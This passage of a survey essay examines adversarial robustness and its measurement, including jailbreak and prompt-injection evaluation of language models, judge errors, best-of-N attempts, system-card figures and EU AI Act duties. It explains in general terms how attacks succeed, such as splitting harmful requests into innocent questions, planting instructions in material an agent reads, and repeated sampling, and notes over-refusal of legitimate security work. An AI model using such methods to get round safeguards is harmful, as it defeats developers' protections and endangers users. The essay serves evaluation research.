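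*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains the likely cause. Robust training makes a model's answers stable around each training example, but this stability only partly extends to new examples. An outsider can therefore guess whether a record was in the training data by perturbing it and checking whether the model's answer changes. Suppose a model withstands this attack on 90% of its training records and 50% of other records. Someone who guesses "in the training data" only when the attack fails will be right about 90% of the training records and 50% of the others. If there are equally many of each, that is 70% correct overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

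If this explanation is right, the leakage should shrink as the difference between training and test robustness shrinks. Song and colleagues did find that the leakage was related to how well a model's robustness generalised. They also found that it depended on the perturbation budget and the model's capacity.

The standard protection is *differential privacy*, which adds carefully chosen noise so that no single record can affect the result much. It does not combine easily with adversarial training. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software for testing such combinations. They surveyed 35 published defences, got 11 working together, and ran over 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small network. They counted two defences as conflicting if combining them worsened a relevant measure by more than 2%.

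In Sharma and colleagues' comparison with earlier work, adversarial training conflicted with all five defences: differential privacy, explanation methods, removal of hidden backdoors after training, and two ways of proving who owns a model. Earlier researchers had reported no conflict with explanation methods or with ownership checks by fingerprinting. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the different results may come from different versions of the defences.

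The timing of a defence also matters. Removing suspicious training examples before adversarial training improved the results of both defences by more than 5%, whereas cleaning up the model afterwards caused a conflict. Even the order of two steps before training could change how well an ownership mark survived. These results show that a company cannot assume a model with several defences has all the benefits that each defence showed when tested separately. However, the published results include no fairness method and only one small network, so they do not support a general law that robustness undermines everything else.

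### Unfamiliar images and unrelated models

The first table gives little support to the hope that a model trained to withstand attacks will also cope with the ordinary changes it meets in use. Adversarially trained models kept 63% of their clean accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles, compared with 60% for ordinary models, but their clean accuracy was lower. Multiplying average clean accuracy by the average share kept suggests that they gave slightly fewer right answers on these images, roughly 47% compared with 49% for ordinary models. On damaged images, the same calculation gives about 46% for the adversarially trained models and 54% for the ordinary ones.

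Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly improved performance on damaged medical images. Whether it helps with natural changes seems to depend on the data and the type of change, so developers have to test for it.

Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration or performance on damaged images or unfamiliar styles. Some training methods improved one of these qualities while worsening another. Models trained on both images and text were as accurate on unfamiliar styles as on normal photographs, while matched ordinary models kept only 56% of their accuracy, but the image-and-text models were less robust to attack.

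A training recipe called A1 had the opposite effect, raising the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12% to 47%, nearly as high as adversarial training did, and cutting the share kept on damaged images from 50% to 6%. Such a large gain without adversarial training is suspicious, and gradient masking may explain some of it. Hesse and colleagues relied mainly on two fairly simple attacks, although they report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

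If an image classifier was trained adversarially on CIFAR or ImageNet, one can reasonably infer that it relies more on shape and, in nearly all cases, is less accurate on clean data than the same design would otherwise be. It probably also treats classes less evenly. Leakage about the training data increased consistently across six training methods, but that evidence dates from 2019. No similar inference is safe about how well the model handles natural changes in the data or how fairly it treats groups of people, because the results differ with the dataset, the type of model and the measure. A forum that cares about those qualities has to ask for them explicitly.

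## Whether the measure carries over to language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, one of which is right, so a tester can count its errors automatically. A chatbot's language model writes free text. It can answer a question about vaccines well or badly in countless ways, and no list of correct labels can separate the good answers from the bad.

A language model is usually considered robust if nobody can get it to do things its developers have ruled out. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse, such as help with a crime. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. For both, testers report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. The *judge* can be a person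 but is more often another language model.

A language model's attack success rate depends on what the testers counted as harmful, who or what judged the responses, and how many tries each attack had. Robust accuracy is measured with a stated perturbation budget and a correct answer for each image, so an attack success rate of 20% is not equivalent to a robust accuracy of 80%.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

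Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an essay for the machine learning conference ICML, that research on attacking and defending language models "is not making any progress" and that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences in the earlier audits.

Robustness is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. For images, the budget limited changes to the input as a rough way to keep the correct answer fixed. But a language model should not give out instructions for a bomb whatever the user types, so testers have no reason to allow only small changes. They still have to exclude trivial successes, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, and there is no agreed standard for which successes are trivial. Harm has no formal definition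 either, and a judge without the relevant expertise may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Finding the worst case is also harder. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixels in tiny amounts, but text changes in whole steps, and nobody can write "harmful" as a loss function. Automated attacks instead optimize a computable substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than these programs do. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed run of AutoAttack on an image classifier. Proofs of robustness are also hard to adapt, because a certificate covers a stated set of inputs and nobody has stated one for language models.

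A language model's response has no correct label to check it against, so testers use a program to judge whether it is harmful. If a developer filters the model's outputs with a similar program, the filter and the judge will miss the same harmful responses, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. A model that refuses every request will get a perfect score, so testers also have to measure whether the model is still useful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make a published result impossible to repeat.

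Prompt injection is a partial exception, because a program can check facts such as whether an agent sent an email it was told not to send. Rando and colleagues accept this but point out that the check requires a realistic environment with working tools, which is expensive to build.

They also reply to four more hopeful views. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that small pixel changes were a toy problem, but think researchers should say whether their work aims to demonstrate harm or to advance scientific understanding. In their view, showing that a widely used model can be made to cause clear harm is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, but scientific understanding needs narrower problems with exact definitions.

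Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because some outputs are wrong in every context. A classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat, whereas a chatbot never has to explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They compare the popular proposal of detecting forbidden content from a model's internal activity to detectors for adversarial images that later attacks defeated.

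Companies may also hope to reduce the risk by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but warn that it prevents outsiders from testing the system thoroughly. Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones, but Rando and colleagues reply that typical attacks may fail more often while the worst case has hardly improved.

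This last reply is persuasive about the worst case, but it also weakens the claim in the essay's title. If evaluation is too poor to show progress, it also can't show that there has been none. On this argument, a forum has good reason to doubt a developer's claim that a new model is robust, but little reason to conclude that the model is no better than the old one.

### Simpler questions

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They think the question of what a developer wanted a model to do is being confused with the question of whether an attacker can make it do something else. For example, some test sets count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. A model that was never trained to withhold such text will score poorly on them even though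 no attack has changed its behaviour.

An important check for faulty attacks on image classifiers does not work for language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models already have no limit on their changes, yet they often fail even against undefended models. A tester who sees a low success rate therefore cannot use this check to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

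Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study smaller problems whose results anyone can verify. A test could cover one narrow harm, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden phrase. The testers would know that a successful input exists and could see at once whether an attack had found one. Schwinn and colleagues also propose public rankings, open models and, for commercial systems, versions that companies promise to keep unchanged for a fixed period.

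The test in which a model protects a key would measure the attack well. If a method cannot find an input that is known to exist, its failure against a commercial chatbot is little evidence that the chatbot is robust. But a model that protects a key may still not resist requests for dangerous information. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that people have defeated leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed, and that real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as a model. They also see an advantage in free text, because a filter can read a response and block it, whereas an image classifier's label gives a filter nothing to inspect.

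Simpler tests would therefore give a forum more reliable results, but on less important questions. Developers will keep publishing attack success rates for realistic harms, so someone has to work out when those rates can be compared.

### How many tries

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use measurement theory from the social sciences to examine whether the measure carries over to language models. Suppose a drug trial reports two-year survival for patients on a new treatment and three-year survival for those on the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but comparing them wouldn't show that the new treatment is better. Chouldechova and colleagues found similarly invalid comparisons in well-known research on jailbreaks.

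They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability:

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big]$$

Here P is a harmful request drawn from 𝒟, the range of requests that matter, L(P) is the system's response when attacked with that request, and s equals 1 if the response truly breaks the rules. In an experiment, testers use a sample of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of s.

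A comparison of two success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two underlying probabilities to be comparable in a way that is relevant to the claim. *Measurement validity* requires each success rate to be a good estimate of its underlying probability. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not make the comparison sound.

Coherence often fails because of how testers combine repeated attempts. The phrase "attack success rate" suggests the share of attempts that work, but researchers usually report the share of *requests* for which the attack worked, and many count a request if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

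$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

For the same model and attack, a tester who reports the best of 50 attempts will get a 64% success rate, and one who reports single attempts will get 2%.

The conversion works only if every request has the same chance of success. Some requests are usually much easier than others, and then the best-of-50 figure depends on how the successes are spread:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Rate for one attempt | Rate for the best of 50 |
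|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for one request in 50, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

A forum therefore cannot work out one kind of rate from the other. It needs to see both, or the results for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, an established automated attack. Their method generated 392 responses to each request, under 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one. GCG got one response per request. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time.

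To test whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance is often enough with 49 tries. The increase therefore came from combining random settings with many tries.

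Chouldechova and colleagues then examined a larger study in which Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request. As a baseline, Chu and colleagues had submitted each plain request once, and 31% succeeded against the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same 160 requests 50 times each, at a highly random setting and without a jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, with a margin of four points, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

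The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable either. Even so, the experiment shows that most of a sophisticated method's apparent advantage could come from the number of tries. A developer who claims that a defence has cut the success rate should have to show that the attackers had as many tries after the change as before.

### What counts as a success

Many of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83% is not the share of cases in which Llama 2 did something harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote the requests to violate companies' usage policies, but some asked how to use adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would get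 a success rate of 100% in this category, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it was unsafe.

The judge is another source of error. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. For single attempts, the success rate that testers should expect to see is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

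In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems each give a harmful response half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag responses written in its style.

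Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1, an early model from Anthropic, noticed that their judges often mistook its distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. Judges can also overstate the success of certain attacks that make a model produce confused text, which a judge may flag as harmful although it contains nothing dangerous.

If testers know the judge's two error rates for a system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true probability:

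$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack. But the correction requires a reasonably good judge. As TPR and FPR get closer, the denominator shrinks, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates produce large mistakes in α. If the two are equal, the success rate contains no information about the system.

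A judge's mistakes distort the results more when a test allows repeated attempts. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently. In a best-of-50 test, attacks on this model would have a measured success rate of about 40%.

### An audit of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges' verdicts on whether responses were harmful with human labels. The researchers used 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set, to attack four open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, one of which repeated the plain request. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful.

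The labellers rated each response from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked, because the labellers judged whether the model had tried to comply. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and a commercial service labelled the other 4,272. The researchers rechecked 90 of the service's labels and agreed in 95% of cases about whether the response was harmful.

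People rated 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the labelled alarms were false. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts are consistent with its remark that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was either 53% or 57%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. When the researchers submitted plain requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HarmBench's own judge was right about as few as 45% of the responses. For the larger of two Gemma models from Google, the same judge was right about 58%.

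Changing the threshold at which a judge flagged a response did not help much. On the Llama model's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure that is unaffected by the threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect judge scores 1. Using several judges did not solve the problem either, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request.

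The title nevertheless overstates the evidence. StrongREJECT had already filtered out the responses it scored as safe, including most of the obvious refusals, so the other judges saw only responses that were truly harmful or that StrongREJECT had wrongly scored as harmful. If 900 of 1,000 responses are refusals that any judge would recognise, and a judge classifies 55 of the other 100 correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. Earlier reports of high agreement between judges and people could therefore be correct too. But an attack success rate depends on the difficult responses, so high overall accuracy does little to show that the rate is reliable.

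The judge's errors can change which attack appears strongest. The researchers corrected success rates by multiplying each by the judge's *precision*, the share of its alarms that were genuine. Best-of-N, an attack that tried each request up to 10,000 times, had the highest reported rate in one of their comparisons and the lowest after correction. That many attempts will turn up rare mistakes by the judge as well as by the model.

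This correction is rough. It can only lower a success rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, and some of those may have been harmful. It may also lower the rate too far when an attack produces many flagged responses to the same request, since the attack succeeds if even one of them is truly harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also identified 41 kinds of request that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rose to 70%. A judge that is wrong about difficult cases three times in ten is still a poor basis for saying that one model is slightly safer than another.

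### Robustness as one score among several

Some benchmarks avoid judges by giving language models tasks with fixed answers. They usually score robustness alongside other qualities, so they are a natural place to look for evidence that the qualities are correlated. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best known. DecodingTrust covers eight aspects of trustworthiness, and TrustLLM includes robustness, fairness, privacy and transparency.

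DecodingTrust's robustness test resembles those for image classifiers. For example, the model has to judge whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. An attack changes the wording in a way that should largely preserve the meaning, and the score depends on how many altered texts the model still classifies correctly. In the fairness test, the model predicts income from the same kind of census records as in Rivas and Frank's study, and its predictions are compared across groups. In the ethics test, the model has to judge whether an action is wrong, sometimes after an instruction meant to make it ignore its principles.

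A good robustness score here means that a model copes with odd wording in a classification task, not that it resists jailbreaks. People call both "robustness", so a developer could quote one to a forum that asked about the other.

Lu and colleagues used these tests to study *quantisation*, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. They compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with two methods. At 8 bits per parameter, both versions scored about the same as the original on every test. At 3 and 4 bits, one method improved the robustness score while the other lowered it by more than 10%. General knowledge scores barely changed at 4 bits, so a company that checked only those would have missed the difference in robustness.

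The scoring rules explain part of the result. Lu and colleagues counted a refusal, or any answer that did not fit the permitted labels, as an error. A smaller, uncompressed Llama model scored 9.3% higher than the original on robustness and refused less often. A refusal is a failure when the question is about a film review, but it is usually the desired response in a jailbreak test. A more cautious model could therefore do worse on Lu and colleagues' measure and better on a jailbreak test.

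Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied another form of compression, which replaces each large table of parameters with two smaller ones. Their results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model show the qualities moving in different directions:

| Quality | Effect of compression |
|---|---|
| Robustness to altered wording | Mixed, but mostly better |
| Revealing emails from the training data | Less often |
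| Revealing personal details from the conversation | More often, unless examples in the prompt encouraged it |
| Judging whether actions are wrong | Worse, by up to 40% without examples |
| Equal treatment by race, sex and age | Mostly worse, though one method changed little |

A buyer who took robustness as a sign of general trustworthiness would have chosen the compressed models, which had worse ethical judgement and were usually less fair. An average of all the scores would also hide the conflict, because a gain in one could cancel a loss in another.

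The measure may account for part of the robustness gain. Asante and colleagues reported how far accuracy fell under attack, not how high it remained. A model that drops from 90% to 70% loses more accuracy than one that drops from 60% to 50%, but it is still right more often under attack. Compression can lower accuracy on ordinary text, so a compressed model may show a smaller drop because it starts from a lower accuracy.

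Robustness can also disappear when a company adapts a model for a new purpose. Asante and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama base model further on mathematics. After jailbreak instructions, the original model accepted immoral actions as "not wrong" 10.2% of the time, while the mathematical version did so 91.8% of the time. Users of the adapted model could have learned almost nothing about its robustness from a score the developer published for the original.

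### Two laboratories' figures

When the leading laboratories release a model, they publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but its card, from February 2026, is unusually useful here because it gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts.

According to VentureBeat, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, the results were much worse:

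| Safeguards | One attempt | By the 200th attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| On | – | 57.1% |

These figures do well on conceptual coherence, as long as readers compare the right ones. The 78.6% and the 57.1% both allow 200 attempts in the same setting, so comparing them is a fair way to measure the safeguards' effect. The safeguards help somewhat, but a persistent attacker still succeeds more often than not. Comparing the 17.8% with another company's best-of-200 rate would repeat the mistake in the survival example.

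Without safeguards, more than a fifth of the attacks had still failed after 200 attempts, although 24 attempts would have been enough to succeed 99% of the time if each had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to exploit than others, or repeated attempts must have tended to fail together. A company could use the results for each situation to decide which tasks to let the model do unsupervised.

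Measurement validity is harder to settle. With prompt injection, a tester can often check directly whether the agent took the forbidden action, so the judge may matter less than it does for jailbreaks. But the figures are valid estimates of the risk to customers only if the tested situations resemble customers' own and the attacks are about as good as the ones real attackers would use. The zero in the coding environment is especially sensitive to the quality of the attacks, because a stronger attack could raise it but not lower it.

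The system tested must also be the one that people use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone reporting a jailbreak success rate in those fields would therefore have to name the version tested, since a result for one could be badly wrong for the other.

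In a more recent comparison, OpenAI tested two models on its own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every request that a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", which is a broader claim than one test set can support.

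Testing both models on the same set of jailbreaks helps make the comparison coherent, provided that each model gets the same number of attempts. But if testers collected the jailbreaks because they worked on the older model, the newer one would look more robust even if it were equally vulnerable to attacks designed for it. A fair comparison would give attackers the same time and resources against each model, as evaluations with adaptive attacks do for image defences.

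Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. A response that does not refuse may be useless to an attacker, and refusing legitimate security work can raise a model's refusal rate. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with separate classifiers and monitoring, so the 8.5% figure does not measure how often such requests would succeed against the whole service. To assess the service's safety, a forum would need success rates for the complete system, the judge's error rates for both models, and the share of harmless requests that each model refuses.

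## Whether a robustness result holds anyone to account

Even if a forum has all the figures it wants and they are all sound, it must still settle the four questions that Cooper and colleagues ask of any accountability arrangement: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A robustness result helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

### Four questions about one failure

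Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to look for tumours. A large company trained the original model, a smaller supplier adapted it to the hospital's scanners, and the hospital's managers decided how doctors should use it. Somebody then alters a scan slightly, so the classifier misses a tumour and the patient's treatment starts months late.

The result is most useful for establishing what someone has to answer for. If the supplier claimed that no change of up to two brightness steps would turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, and the change in this case was smaller, the forum can say exactly what went wrong with the classifier. But the patient's complaint is about the delay, and whether a doctor should have caught the mistake depends on how the hospital used the classifier, which attacks on the model can't reveal.

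Tests can also provide evidence about who contributed to the failure. If the original model withstands attacks on 60% of scans and the adapted one on only 5%, the adaptation evidently removed most of the protection. Cooper and colleagues recommend such audits at each stage of development, because a single test of the finished product cannot show where a problem entered. But the two figures don't show whether the company should have warned the supplier, the supplier should have tested again, or the hospital should have asked. The accountable party also doesn't have to be the one who caused the harm. A law may hold an executive accountable because of their position, or an organisation because it can afford to pay or can best explain what happened.

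A robustness result does not establish who may demand an explanation. Cooper and colleagues' list of candidates includes the people harmed, their lawyers, campaign groups, journalists, government agencies and professional societies. They also point out a difficulty with harms that result from error rates. If the classifier is less robust on scans of older patients, all of those patients face a higher risk, but only some are harmed. A score for each age group would show the difference in robustness, but people would still have to decide whether the developer owes an explanation to the whole group or only to the patients whose tumours the classifier missed.

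The remaining questions are when an actor must answer and what it then owes. According to Cooper and colleagues, a robustness claim specifies what to expect of a model, but not when a departure from that expectation calls for a remedy. In the hospital's case, even if everyone agreed that the supplier's promise about two brightness steps was false, that would not settle whether the supplier must withdraw the classifier, retrain it, warn other hospitals, pay the patient, or only correct its documentation. A contract, a statute or a court has to determine that.

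### How a guarantee becomes an excuse

Cooper and colleagues' argument that robustness testing helps accountability has a less comfortable counterpart. A mathematical guarantee can also help a developer avoid blame.

Their example is again the tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. Over 10,000 scans, its engineers expect about 600 errors. If it makes 600, it has performed as promised, and they can tell each patient whose tumour it missed that some errors were bound to happen. People chose the training data and the type of model, decided that 94% was good enough, and released the detector with or without a second check by a doctor, but the engineers' answer can make the 6% look like a natural property of the system.

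A program can stay within its guaranteed error rate and still fail badly. If 6% of the scans show tumours, a program that calls every scan healthy is right 94% of the time and misses every tumour. Its developer could truthfully report that it met a guarantee of at most 6% error.

Cooper and colleagues notice that a developer can alternate between two excuses. If a patient objects that a tumour detector's overall error rate doesn't justify their own misdiagnosis, the developer calls the misdiagnosis a bug. If the patient then objects that somebody should have fixed the bug, the developer replies that the detector meets its specification. Developers may also attribute a missed tumour to chance, because changing the order of a model's training examples can noticeably change how well it detects tumours.

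Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 93% and a robust accuracy of 75%, the latter slightly above the best-supported CIFAR-10 record. Out of every 100 test images, it gets seven wrong without any attack and another 18 only when they are attacked. If an attack on the deployed model causes harm, the developer can say it had documented that the model would fail on a quarter of attacked images.

This is a worse excuse than the one for the tumour detector, because an attacker doesn't have to accept the average. If each image has an independent 25% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one of ten is vulnerable is

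$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$$

An attacker who finds that image can submit it repeatedly. The share of attacks that succeed in use could therefore approach 100% without contradicting the published 75%, which describes a set of test images, not the inputs that attackers will choose.

If the attacker's change exceeded the perturbation budget, the developer can also reply that it never claimed the model would withstand such a change. If a researcher later finds a stronger attack that lowers the score to 60%, the developer can say that 75% was correct for the attacks known at the time. Each reply may be true, and together the replies cover nearly everything that could go wrong, unless the developer misreported the original test.

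A single counterexample can disprove a promise about a particular image, or about every image the model classifies correctly. But robust accuracy is an average over a test set, so one successful attack does not refute a claim of 75% robust accuracy, just as one missed tumour does not refute a claim of 94% clean accuracy. A developer who wants to be answerable for individual failures would have to say which inputs the promise covers. Even a certificate from randomised smoothing has a small stated chance of being wrong, which a developer could cite if the certificate failed.

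Developers can also avoid accountability by choosing which measure to report. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, whose risk-assessment tool showed bias. The company blamed conflicts between mathematical definitions of fairness and pointed to one measure on which no bias was detectable. Similarly, a developer whose model does badly under ℓ∞ changes could publish its ℓ2 score.

Error rates are still worth publishing. A developer who publishes none can still say that all models make mistakes, and nobody can check whether this one makes more than it should. The remedy is to treat the failure rate as somebody's decision, and to ask who accepted 25% for this use and what they did about it. For some harms, Cooper and colleagues favour *strict liability*, which makes a party pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. The developer would then owe compensation for a missed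 tumour even if the miss fell within the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being liable, which means compensating a victim, from being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for what happened.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to making adversarial robustness a legal duty. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It names adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

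The article's terms do not match those of machine learning researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within a system or its surroundings, while adversarial examples appear in the next paragraph, under cybersecurity. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) could therefore do well on "robustness" in the Act's sense while its classifier fails against every white-box attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to connect the legal terms with the research and finds shortcomings in the provisions. It distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training data.

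Article 15 sets no minimum score for robustness or cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, and its technical solutions for cybersecurity must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't specify a metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but it doesn't prescribe a unit.

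Compliance does not require a robust model. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and backup or fail-safe plans can count towards robustness. A bank that built its own credit-scoring model could in principle comply even if the model were fragile, as long as it caught suspicious applications and sent them to a trained employee. This is sensible, since companies can often manage attacks by other means. But the law regulates the whole system and robust accuracy measures only the model, so it is at best indirect evidence of compliance.

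"Appropriate" has meaning in law, but somebody has to interpret it. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art risk mitigation, along with criteria for adjusting controls such as technical robustness to the level of risk. On this approach, a robustness result of 75% might be more than enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for screening scans.

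Under the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance, while many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body. National authorities can investigate both. But nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

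### The unfinished standards

The details that Article 15 leaves out should come from *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities then have to prove that it does not.

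Only a small part of this is ready. The Commission announced the first such reference, to EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es). That standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, not how well a model performs.

The standards bodies first covered robustness and accuracy in a joint draft, which appears in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). They have since separated the two. The German institute's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists robustness as part 5 of the series and gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk duties would have applied under the original timetable.

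Standards work has progressed further on adversarial examples, because they fall under cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, and in Germany the DIN consultation closed on 15 July. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and deciding when to test again during a system's life. These are largely the elements of a threat model, which robustness researchers spent years urging one another to specify. Providers would also have to document the threats, the vulnerabilities, the measures they took and the tests.

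The draft says it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it includes a clause on acceptance criteria. These criteria probably guide providers in setting limits for their own systems, since a single limit could hardly suit both a credit-scoring program and a surgical device. The introduction allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if the provider justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. It also states that nobody can eliminate every risk.

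The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. This definition would exclude the attack by Gilmer and colleagues' pirate, who adds a wide border to the video of a boxing match. The attack would still count as *model evasion*, the draft's separate term for any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. But a provider who tested only against small changes could quote the definition of an adversarial example in its defence.

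It also matters who writes these documents, since they may decide what a court or regulator treats as adequate. To save time, the standards bodies agreed in 2025 that a draft that does well in consultation could skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, as the European Ombudsman records in the background to its inquiry. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The writers of a robustness standard would thus have their own conduct to explain.

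### Testing duties for general-purpose models

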